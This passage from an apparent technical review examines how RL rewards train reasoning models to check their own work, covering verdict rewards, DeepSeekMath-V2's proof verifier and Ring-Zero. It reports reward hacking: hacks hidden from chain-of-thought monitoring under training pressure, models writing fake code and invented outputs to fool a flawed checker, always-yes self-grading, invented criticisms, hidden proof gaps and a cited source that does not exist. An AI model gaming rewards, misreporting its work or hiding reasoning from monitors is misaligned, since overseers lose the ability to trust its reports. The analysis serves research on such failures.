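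In the first, angle 1 in a diagram measures 123 degrees and the model has to find angle 11. It reasons that the two angles are equal but then answers 57. Its reflection doesn't mention this contradiction, and instead criticizes the assumption that the lines are parallel and recommends steps to confirm that the angles are different. On the second attempt, the model finds no geometric reason for any answer, looks at the answer choices and settles on 123, which is correct. The paper labels this effective self-reflection, and the reward would count it as a fix. A deliberate mistake might also look like this, with a wrong answer that contradicts the reasoning before it, but a single example can't establish that the mistake was deliberate.

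In a chemistry example, the model calculates that an element has 24 valence electrons, but the main-group elements in the question have at most eight. The reflection begins, "The initial reasoning is correct but can be simplified", then shortens the argument, repeats the 24 and keeps the same answer. Wan and colleagues present this as the model refining a correct solution.

A third example is better because the reflection identifies a real error, which the model then fixes. The model has to find the cost of a fence around a piece of land, and its first attempt includes lines inside the boundary. The reflection points this out, and the second attempt leaves those lines out and reaches the right total. The model does not follow the reflection's other advice, to find two missing lengths with Pythagoras's theorem, and instead reads their sum from the diagram.

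The reward gives the angle example and the fence example the same 0.5 for effectiveness. A human or model judge could have checked whether a few hundred reflections identified the actual error. Rewards for correct self-judgement partly address this by scoring the model's verdict on its own answer.

### Training on written reasoning at Google

Training on the wording of a chain of thought can change the wording without removing the behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing small, non-production run to estimate the effect of training on the chain of thought. During the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable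 run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

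## Rewards for judging one's own work correctly

SRPO's reward for useful reflection depended on the second answer, not on whether the reflection before it was accurate. A more direct method is to ask a model whether its answer is right and reward the model when its verdict matches an automatic check. Chen and colleagues tested a version that rewards only correct verdicts.

### Training on verdicts alone

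They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on competition-style maths problems. Each of the 1,000 training steps has five parts:

1. The current model answers 128 questions, eight times each.
2. A rule-based checker labels each answer right or wrong.
3. The program discards malformed and overlong answers, along with every question that the model got wrong all eight times.
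4. It picks 128 of the remaining answers, spread over many questions, so that half are right and half are wrong.
5. The model judges each selected answer eight times. A verdict that matches the checker's label earns the reward, and GRPO updates the model on its verdicts.

The model gets no reward for solving a problem. The answers from the first part serve only as material to judge, so the model also gains nothing by writing answers that are easy to judge.

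Because each batch is balanced, the model can't raise its reward by always giving the same verdict.

In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) describe what can happen without this balance. Their model writes a solution and a verdict in the same response. Early in training, it called nearly all its answers correct, but its verdicts still became more accurate because its answers were improving. They call this free-riding. The model learned to spot its mistakes only after the improvement in its answers slowed.

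### Accuracy and length after verdict training

Chen and colleagues compared verdict training with ordinary training, which rewards right answers. The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary training: accuracy (%) | Ordinary training: tokens | Verdict training: accuracy (%) | Verdict training: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 1,604 | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 3,273 | 29.5 | 1,936 |
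| 7B | 38.9 | 4,458 | 38.4 | 1,152 |

Models rewarded for judging their own work correctly, but never for solving problems, solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. The 7B model used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart. It scored higher on MATH-500 (74.7% to 70.9%) but lower on AIME 2025 (11.7% to 18.1%), a gap of about two problems out of 30.

However, ordinary training may have been a weak baseline. The comparison doesn't include the models before this training, but Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the same 7B model without further training in *Trust, But Verify*. The model scored 73.8% on MATH-500, higher than the 70.9% that Chen and colleagues report after 1,000 steps of ordinary training. On AIME 2024 it scored 10.0%, compared with 16.3% after ordinary training. The two groups used different sampling settings, so the scores aren't strictly comparable,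 but they suggest that ordinary training helped on hard problems and did little on easier ones, which makes it an easier baseline to match.

Chen and colleagues think the responses get shorter because the model learns to recognize when a solution is probably wrong, so it checks at the right moments and skips the empty checks. That may be part of the reason, but judging an answer can also give the model practice at solving, since it can work through the problem again and compare the results. If the answer it is judging is right, this approach earns the reward only when the new solution is also right, which is almost the same as an ordinary outcome reward. In the paper's notation, the judging prompt contains the question and the answer but not the chain of thought, which would make solving the problem again the natural approach. Counting the verdicts that contain a fresh solution would show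 how much of the gain came from this practice.

### Verdict accuracy and planted mistakes

All the models then judged the same solutions, written by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Before training | After ordinary training | After verdict training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
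| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to verify solutions, but their results support this only for the two smaller models, one of which got worse at verifying. Ordinary training raised the 7B model's verification score by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from verdict training. Pan and colleagues similarly found that the gap between the verdict and answer rewards shrank as their models got larger. They suggest that larger models learn more of the verification skill in pretraining. Three model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a dedicated reward may matter most for small models.

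A test with planted mistakes is better evidence that the skill carries over to ordinary reasoning. GPT-4.1 rewrote the openings of Qwen's solutions to 1,545 problems to include errors, and each model had to continue from there. The verdict-trained model reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained model, while ordinary training helped only marginally. The prompt didn't ask for a verdict, so the model had to deal with the error on its own. It might have noticed the error, which would be self-verification, or ignored the opening and started again, which would be useful but wouldn't be self-verification.

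Verdicts can also help choose among several answers. Adding the verdict-trained 1.5B model's verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench. Doing the same with the ordinarily trained model lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0%. These changes are small, but their directions are consistent with only the verdict-trained model's verdicts being informative.

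### Combining solving and judging

Chen and colleagues also tried two schedules that use both rewards. One trains the model to judge for 400 steps and then to solve for 600. The other alternates between a few steps of solving and a period of judging the answers from the solving steps. They compared both schedules with a method based on *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, which trains both skills in every step.

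| Schedule | 1.5B (%) | 3B (%) | 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternating between judging and solving worked best, beating ordinary training at all three model sizes by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Judging first and then solving scored within half a point of judging alone, so the 600 steps of solving added almost nothing to average accuracy. That is odd if the two skills complement each other, as the paper argues. Differences of about a point can also come from the random seed.

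Verdict training also uses more computation for the same number of steps, because it has to generate answers before it can generate verdicts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### "Trust, But Verify" and the constant-verdict problem

In May 2025, Liu and colleagues, a team based mainly at Tencent, used a method called RISE to train models to solve problems and judge their own solutions together. A correct boxed answer earns 1, an incorrect one −0.5, and a response without a boxed answer −1. The model then receives some of its own responses with these scoring rules and has to predict each response's score. PPO updates the model on the solutions and predictions together. The team started from Qwen2.5 base models and compared RISE with the same training without the predictions.

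The last column of the table shows the score a judge would get by calling every RISE answer wrong, assuming that every response contains a boxed answer. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, plain → RISE (%) | Correct verdicts, plain → RISE (%) | Always "wrong" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 → 24.4 | 26.8 → 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3B | 32.5 → 33.5 | 35.8 → 74.3 | 66.5 |
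| 7B | 41.7 → 42.9 | 46.6 → 69.2 | 57.1 |

The plain models' verdict scores are only slightly higher than their accuracy, as expected of models that approve nearly everything they write. RISE clearly changed this, but the smallest model's average improvement is no larger than it would have gained by rejecting every answer. On AIME 2024, that model's verdicts scored 85.0%, but only 2.9% of its answers were right, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 97%.

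The MATH-500 results are more convincing. The 1.5B model solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 75.9% of its answers correctly, whereas giving every answer the same verdict would have been right at most 54.6% of the time. So RISE did teach some real self-verification, although the averages exaggerate how much. Its effect on problem solving was small (0.4 to 1.2 points).

One printed example contrasts an incomplete check with a sound one. The problem is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The plain 7B model proposes 222, writes "Let's verify", confirms that 222 is divisible by 2 and 3, and concludes that it is a multiple of 30 without testing divisibility by 5. The RISE model proposes 2220 and checks both the final zero and the sum of the digits. Its answer was already right before the check, so the example doesn't show the model correcting a mistake.

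FABSVer later got better verdicts than RISE in 51–71% of the training time by putting the solution and the verdict in one response. In the required format, the rewards are:

- 1 for a right answer that the model calls correct
- 0.5 for a right answer that it calls incorrect
- 0.25 for a wrong answer that it calls incorrect
- 0 for a wrong answer that it calls correct

Suppose the model assigns probability $p$ to its answer being right. Calling the answer correct earns $p$ on average, and calling it incorrect earns $0.5p + 0.25(1-p)$. Saying "correct" therefore earns more whenever $p$ is above one third, even though an answer with $p$ below one half is more likely wrong than right. Raising the 0.5 to 0.75 would move the threshold to one half, so "correct" would mean that the answer is more likely right than wrong by the model's estimate.

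### DeepSeekMath-V2's proof verifier

All of these methods need a final answer to compare with a reference. Proofs don't have one, and DeepSeek-AI points out that a model can reach a correct final answer by faulty reasoning. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to grade proofs and used it to provide the reward.

They collected 17,503 proof problems from a competition website and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal error got 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and gives a score $s'$. If the mathematicians' score is $s$, and the response follows the required format, the verifier earns

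$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a flawed proof at 0.5 gets full marks even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. The mathematicians' score rates the proof without identifying its faults, so the verifier could learn to invent plausible criticisms.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians rated the verifier's criticisms, and the team used these ratings to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults exist and justify the score. Its rating, $R_{\text{meta}}$, is 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the verifier's reward:

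$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The verifier now gets no reward for a correct score if its criticism is entirely invented. On held-out proofs, the average rating of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the ratings came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so the verifier may have partly learned to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are sound. New ratings by mathematicians would be a better test of whether the criticisms improved.

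The second check is also designed to catch only invented faults, not missed ones, which the score term covers. Its instructions are to accept a criticism that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors.

As the proofs got better, their errors became harder to find, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to mathematicians or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

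*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) avoids human labels in another way. Models often can't find the gap in a solution on their own, but they can when they also see a reference solution. The method trains the model to write the same kind of criticism without the reference, and also rewards correct verdicts.

### Rewarding a proof with an honest assessment

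DeepSeek-AI also wanted the model that writes the proofs to judge them well. At first, when the team asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore trained it to produce a proof $Y$ followed by a self-assessment $Z$, with this reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

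$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the model's own score is to the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the criticisms in the model's self-assessment. The prompt explains the grading rules and includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

Suppose the model writes a proof that skips a step, and the verifier gives it 0.5. The proof earns $0.76 \times 0.5 = 0.38$. If the model describes the gap and scores itself 0.5, it gets the full 0.24 for its assessment, for a total of 0.62. If it hides the gap and gives itself a perfect score, it is off by 0.5, so the assessment earns 0.12 and the total is 0.50. The table shows other cases under the same rules.

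| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-assessment | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No faults, scores itself 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Describes the real gap, scores itself 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | No faults, scores itself 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Describes only a false gap, scores itself 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | Describes the fatal error, scores itself 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
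| 0 | No faults, scores itself 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model receives a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it. If it fills the gap before finishing, the total reward rises from 0.62 to 1.00. A perfect assessment of a hopeless proof receives only 0.24, so the reward does not encourage the model to write bad proofs that are easy to criticize.

GRPO's tie effect helps reward honest self-assessment here. If every proof in a group has a minor gap, the proofs get the same score, so only the self-assessments affect the advantages. If two responses admit the gap and two hide it, the honest ones get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

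In the fourth row, a model that detects a minor gap but names the wrong one gets 0.38, less than the 0.50 for claiming that nothing is wrong. If it names the real gap with probability $q$, reporting a gap earns $0.38 + 0.24q$ on average, which exceeds 0.50 only when $q$ is above one half. The reward therefore discourages the model from reporting a real gap that it probably can't name. Adding a smaller reward for the right score alone would reduce this problem but would also partly reopen the loophole that meta-verification was meant to close.

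### DeepSeekMath-V2's results

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both scores were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on DeepSeek's own verifier.

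These results depend on a very large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, making 4,096 analyses in the first round. It then used the criticisms to revise the most promising proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. The model did all the writing and checking itself. A proof it had judged sound 64 times was usually sound, which is strong evidence that its checking worked, at least when repeated many times.

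A smaller experiment tested the self-assessments more directly. The model attempted the 31 problems on the 2024 olympiad shortlist and revised each proof until it gave itself a perfect score or reached eight attempts. Average proof quality improved substantially as the team allowed more attempts. Among 32 proofs of the same problem, the one the model rated highest was much better than the average. But DeepSeek's verifier graded the proofs, and the training had rewarded the model for agreeing with that verifier. The model's apparent skill at picking good proofs could therefore come partly from having learned to predict the grader.

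Shao and colleagues don't report a run without the self-assessment term, so it is unclear how much that term, with its weight of 0.24, contributed beyond a good verifier, a strong base model and a lot of computing power. They say that when the final model could not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs, though they don't give a rate. This is a clear change from the model that called its flawed proofs correct.

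### When the judge is wrong

Chen and colleagues' checker compares final answers and rarely makes mistakes, whereas DeepSeek's verifier is a language model with its own weaknesses. How much errors matter depends on their pattern as well as their frequency.

Random errors do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of responses. With 20% of groups reversed, the score stayed within about a point of the 0.890 from clean training, although the uncertainty allows a loss of almost three points. Reversing a group's results changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1 - 2p)$ times the correct one. At 20%, that factor is 0.6, so the average update is weaker but in the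 same direction.

With 10% noise, the best score was lower when the errors affected individual responses (0.864) than when they affected whole groups (0.891). This may be because errors on individual responses can break ties. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the judge reverses every verdict, they still tie and none gets an advantage. But if the judge mistakenly approves only one of them, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65.

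Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. A 30-billion-parameter judge led to a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 for real tests. A 4-billion-parameter judge led to 0.704, still well above the untrained model's 0.487. They did one run with each judge, and the judges differed in both the number and kind of errors they made.

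Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn to cause them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted one flaw at a time in the checker:

- When the checker rejected right answers in a common layout, the models dropped the layout and eventually learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.
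- When it accepted near misses, it was approving almost everything by about step 50, and improvement stalled.
- When it accepted any response containing "Certainly", the models began their responses with that word and still mostly did the arithmetic, but they stopped improving too early.
- When it accepted any response containing "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. The models wrote imitation Python code and made up its output.

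The "python" checker made few mistakes at the start because the models rarely wrote the word, so its error rate before training gave little warning. In another test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it made more errors. Egashira and colleagues conclude that developers need to know what kinds of mistakes a judge makes, and false approvals are the most worrying.

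DeepSeekMath-V2's reward penalizes honest self-evaluation wherever the verifier has a blind spot, because it rewards agreement with the verifier rather than accuracy. Suppose the verifier overlooks a certain kind of gap and gives such proofs a perfect score. A model then gets 1.00 if its self-evaluation omits the gap and gives the proof full marks, but at most 0.88 if it reports the gap and scores the proof 0.5, even if the meta-verifier agrees that the gap exists. The automatic labelling could preserve the blind spot, since a proof gets 1 when no analysis finds a genuine fault. Repeated analyses help only if the verifier sometimes detects the gap. The expert grading suggests that such blind spots were uncommon in the final competition proofs, but it can't rule them out elsewhere.

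The worst arrangement is to use the model's own verdict as its reward. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and had it grade its own responses against a checklist. Chen and colleagues compared each verdict with an outside label, but in this run a "yes" from the model was the reward. The model could earn more by following the instructions better or by judging more leniently, and it became more lenient. Its reward rose while its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse".

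They prevented it by also training the model to judge examples with known labels and by penalizing "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed the checklist as a whole. Adding graded examples from the current run and taking eight votes on each item brought the score to 77.0% after 100 steps. *$V_1$* (2026), which trains one model to write programs and compare pairs of them, guards against a related problem by giving a positive reward only for scores close to 0 or 1, so the model can't collect rewards by hedging.

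A separate judge worked better in Dash and colleagues' experiments. With a 20-billion-parameter model grading the checklists, the score reached 82.4% after 200 steps and 84.2% after 500. In a test on the untrained model's responses, this judge wrongly approved about 28% of the checklist items that the responses had failed, but the model in training could not make it more lenient.

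## Ring-Zero: a simple reward at one trillion parameters

Verdict rewards and proof verifiers make the plain outcome reward much more complex. In July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues, based mainly at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, tested a simpler reward in *Ring-Zero*. They applied zero RL to two base models, one with 104 billion parameters and one with a trillion, using DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward for correct answers and tags. They report that the smaller model needed an extra, hand-designed reward before it structured and checked its reasoning, while the larger one did both without it. If they are right, many of the auxiliary rewards described so far may only be workarounds for small models.

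### Four stages of training

A response earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the right format. Early in training, a rule-based checker graded the answers. Later problems had answers that could take several valid forms, so the team replaced the checker with a language model that was given the response and the reference answer. They don't report how often this model was wrong.

Training had four stages:

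1. The team applied reinforcement learning to the base model, with 16 responses per question. The token limit rose from about 4,000 to 64,000, doubling every 800 steps.
2. In self-distillation, the trained model answered each question several times. The team kept the shortest correct response and had the model cut any passages it considered redundant. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the results.
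3. A second round of reinforcement learning used a different loss, which stopped responses from growing without limit.
4. A third round sorted questions into three tiers with limits of about 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. Each tier had its own system prompt, so a user can choose how long the model reasons.

The scores are averages over 64 attempts at each problem. HMMT is a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT.

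| Model and stage | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104B, first reinforcement learning | 71.2 | 65.3 | 50.3 |
| 104B, fine-tuned on a first-stage model's solutions | 86.2 | 78.0 | 62.6 |
| 1T, first reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 84.2 | 66.2 |
| 1T, self-distillation | 92.3 | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| 1T, second reinforcement learning | 93.5 | 92.5 | 78.1 |
| 1T, third reinforcement learning, high setting | 93.2 | 91.4 | 78.4 |
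| 1T, third reinforcement learning, medium setting | 90.9 | 90.8 | 74.1 |
| 1T, third reinforcement learning, low setting | 82.3 | 68.8 | 52.5 |

The second-stage model scored 92.5% on AIME 2026, higher than only one of the eight leading models in the paper's comparison, but this is a strong result for a model that learned from no human-written solutions after pretraining. The medium setting scored almost as well, using about 8,000 tokens on average.

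The training was more complicated than the reward. On the 104B model, one run had no penalty for drifting from a reference model and crashed. Another collapsed within about 800 steps because the training and sampling software computed slightly different probabilities for the same text.

### The undefined reward for the smaller model

Tang and colleagues report in a single sentence that they found a hand-designed reward necessary to guide the 104B model toward structured formatting and self-verification. They give no formula or weight for the reward and no scores with and without it, and the appendices don't define it. It could have counted headings, as Open-R1's step reward does, or reflective words, as REA-RL does, or it could have scored the model's verdicts on its own answers. These rewards encourage very different behaviors, so readers can't tell what kind of help the smaller model needed.

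The sentence is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes the reward as accuracy plus format "throughout training" and compares the two sizes under "identical training configurations". If the 104B model in that comparison had the extra reward, the configurations weren't identical. If it didn't, the extra reward was used in a run that the paper doesn't report.

Tang and colleagues call such rewards "completely redundant" at a trillion parameters. Testing this would take a second run at that scale with the extra reward, to see whether the model checked its work more often or more accurately. Without that run, they can show only that some structure and checking appear without the reward.

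The lab's other work is another reason for caution. SGLang's *Ring 2.5 1T*, a guide to running a separately released model of the same size and family, lists "dense rewards for rigorous reasoning process feedback" among that model's features. The guide also reports that the model achieved gold-medal results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs.

Some independent evidence suggests that small models need different rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool and compared three rewards. The plain exact-match reward did worst with all three random seeds, even when the model was scored on exact matches. But the study covered only one model and measured its answers, not how well it checked them.

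The 104B model was capable of better reasoning than it had learned through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning its base model on solutions from a first-stage model gave 86.2% on AIME 2024, 15 points more than reinforcement learning had. Size may therefore matter more for discovering a way of reasoning than for using one. Gandhi and colleagues found something similar with their small Llama, which improved little from an outcome reward until it had been given examples of backtracking.

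Pretraining could also explain some of the checking. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the previous generation of Ling models was trained on 20 trillion tokens, with the share of mathematics, code and other reasoning data rising from 32% to 46%. If Ling-2.5's developers used a similar mixture, its base models were probably trained on many worked solutions that included checks. Tang and colleagues don't measure how often either base model checked its work before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the checking the reward produced.

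### Selected transcripts and no counts

The evidence for the larger model's behaviour consists of selected transcripts. Tang and colleagues describe five behaviours: human-sounding remarks, structured formatting, self-verification, parallel reasoning and "context anxiety". They don't count these in either model. The transcripts show that the behaviours occur, but not that they are common, that training made them more common, or that the 104B model lacked them. In July 2026, the Hugging Face page for *Ring-Zero* linked to no model or dataset that other researchers could use to count them.

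In the main example of self-verification, the model has to find the volume of liquid 2 feet deep in a horizontal tank that is 20 feet long and 8 feet across. The model does check its work, comparing its result from integration with a standard formula. Both give $\frac{320\pi}{3} - 80\sqrt{3}$, which is correct. Since the answer was already right, the example doesn't show the model catching an error.

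In a probability problem, the model derives a function of two variables and confirms that it equals 1 when both are zero, as it must. This test is weak because a function with the variables swapped would also pass. The model then considers each variable separately, which could expose a swap.

In one worked solution in the appendix, a step labelled "verification" misses the weak point of the argument. The HMMT problem reduces to assigning the integers from 1 to 250 to eight groups so that a certain sum is as small as possible. The solution's stated rule is that groups belonging to more sets get smaller numbers, and that size only breaks ties. But it then puts a group that belongs to four sets ahead of one that belongs to six. This order gives 499, the right answer, while the stated rule would give 518. The order works because it puts the smallest groups first, but the solution never gives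 this reason. The last step, "Verification and result", adds up the numbers without testing the order. The printed solution may be a shortened version, but an accuracy reward would score it the same as a sound argument.

In the example of parallel reasoning, a bride steps towards or away from a church as her father hands her 10 red and 10 white roses in random order. In the model's output, she first enters the church if she reaches position +10, which has a probability of 1 in 184,756. The final answer, 10/11, is the probability of reaching +1. The output cites several approaches and expresses confidence, but the printed excerpt doesn't explain why the condition changed.

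Tang and colleagues trace the human-sounding remarks, such as "brain fart" and "I'll wing it", to internet forums in the pretraining data. They attribute the checking to reinforcement learning, but phrases about checking could come from the same forums.

Self-distillation also affected how much the model checked its work, because the team removed repetitive verification steps from the training examples at that stage. They don't say which stage produced the transcripts. This editing may also explain much of the model's brevity. On AIME problems that it and four other models all solved, it used an average of 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others.

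A judging model also rated Ring-Zero's reasoning as easier to follow than that of the same four models. The judge was told to ignore whether the final answer was correct, so this comparison measures readability more than the quality of the checks.

### A format rule that makes the model stop

Tang and colleagues tested two format rewards on the 104B model. The loose version required only the thinking tags. The strict version also required answer tags and required the response to end immediately after the closing answer tag.

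Under the loose version, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The model had learned to append endless garbled text after its answer. This text didn't lower the reward, because the tags were in place and the checker could still find the answer. The strict version stopped the growth by giving credit only to responses that ended properly.

A format reward is better used to teach the model to end its response than to encourage reasoning. A program can check exactly whether the response has ended, without evaluating the text between the thinking tags. *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used no format reward, but a project that drops it still needs some way to teach the model to stop.

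### Guessing near the token limit

The strict rule may also have encouraged guessing. Tang and colleagues report that as the model approaches its perceived token limit, it abandons its reasoning and guesses, a behaviour they call context anxiety. They explain that an improperly formatted response earns nothing, whereas a guess might be right.

The incentive is stronger than that, because a wrong guess in the right format always earns 1. Suppose the model is running out of room and has a probability $q$ of reaching the right answer in time. If it continues, it earns 2 if it succeeds and 0 if it hits the limit, for an average of $2q$. Guessing earns at least 1, so continuing is better only if $q$ is above one half, even when the guess is sure to be wrong. If the format term were worth 0.1, the threshold would fall to about 9%. GRPO's tie effect strengthens the incentive further if every other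 response in the group hits the limit.

The only transcript of context anxiety is less clear than this explanation. The model has to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn. It writes about "the time I've invested" and gives what it calls an educated guess of 20, which counts only the smallest triangles. The correct count is 110, since each triangle is formed by the diagonal, one of the 11 horizontal lines, and one of the 10 vertical lines that don't cross that horizontal line on the diagonal.

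It then writes that it "found a reference" giving the same result, although the paper describes no search tool. Here the reflection supports a wrong answer with an apparently invented source. The paper doesn't report the response's length, so the model may have stopped working through the problem because it was tedious rather than because the response was near the length limit.

Cognition, an AI company, had already used the term for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition said the model sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of space (Fortune, 2025).

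### Length inertia and the choice of loss

Tang and colleagues use the term "length inertia" for the tendency of responses to keep growing even when the problems don't require it. During the first stage, responses became longer even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt. In another test, on the 104B model, raising the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 nearly doubled the average response length but barely improved the reward.

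The Ring-Zero paper says the model learns that using more tokens is a safer way to collect reward. But the reward doesn't depend on length, and when all 16 responses to an easy question are right and properly formatted, GRPO makes no update from that question. The growth in response length on those questions must therefore come from what the model learns on other questions.

The loss, the formula that turns advantages into updates, is part of the cause. A token-level loss gives every token the same weight, as in Dr. GRPO, while a sample-level loss divides by response length, as in the original GRPO. On the 104B model, the token-level loss made responses considerably longer, while the sample-level loss kept their length flat. The team therefore used the token-level loss in the first stage, to encourage long reasoning, and the sample-level loss after self-distillation.

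This seems to contradict *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which blames division by length for long wrong answers and found that Dr. GRPO curbed the growth.

A simplified model shows how both results could hold. Suppose a response can end after any token with the same probability $h$, and training changes only $h$. A response of $L$ tokens contains one decision to stop and $L - 1$ decisions to continue. Reinforcing it changes the log-odds of stopping in proportion to $1 - hL$. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so the total changes are

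$$\Delta_{\text{token}} \propto -h\sum_i A_i L_i \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{sample}} \propto \sum_i \frac{A_i}{L_i}$$

where a positive change makes responses shorter. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the token-level loss lengthens responses if the right answers are longer on average. The sample-level loss depends on $1/L$, so the shortest responses matter most, and responses tend to get longer if the shortest ones are wrong.

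| Two right answers (tokens) | Two wrong answers (tokens) | Token-level loss | Sample-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 100 and 1,500 | Shorter | Longer |
| 100 and 1,500 | 500 and 500 | Longer | Shorter |

Dr. GRPO's experiment may have been closer to the case where some wrong answers ramble. Ring-Zero's first stage may have been closer to the case where some right answers need a lot of working, since base models tend to write short responses and many of the problems were hard. The model in the example also uses the same stopping probability for every question, so learning to write longer answers to hard questions lengthens its answers to easy ones too, as in length inertia. Tang and colleagues don't report the lengths of right and wrong answers separately, so this explanation is untested.

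In other experiments, too, the result depended on the model and the data. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, a vision model trained with the same loss gave much shorter responses when it trained only on a set of questions about images, but longer ones when the training also included harder maths problems. *Balanced Aggregation* compared the sample-level and token-level losses on two Qwen models. In one pair of runs with Qwen3-1.7B, final accuracy was 46.1% with the sample-level loss and 43.5% with the token-level loss. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data, the token-level loss did better, at 32.9% to 31.7%.

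In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a token-level loss also produced longer responses, but they weren't always more accurate.

### Pass@1024 and the two phases

Tang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. They tracked pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 sampled answers to a problem is correct. It rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept improving. They plot these results but give no numbers in the text.

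Tang and colleagues interpret the result as two phases. In the "discovery" phase, training brings out abilities that the model already had but rarely used. In the "sharpening" phase, it makes the model use them more consistently. Because they also say that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond what pretraining provides, their "discovery" phase is closer to the amplification described earlier than to learning something entirely new. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) had already proposed a two-stage account.

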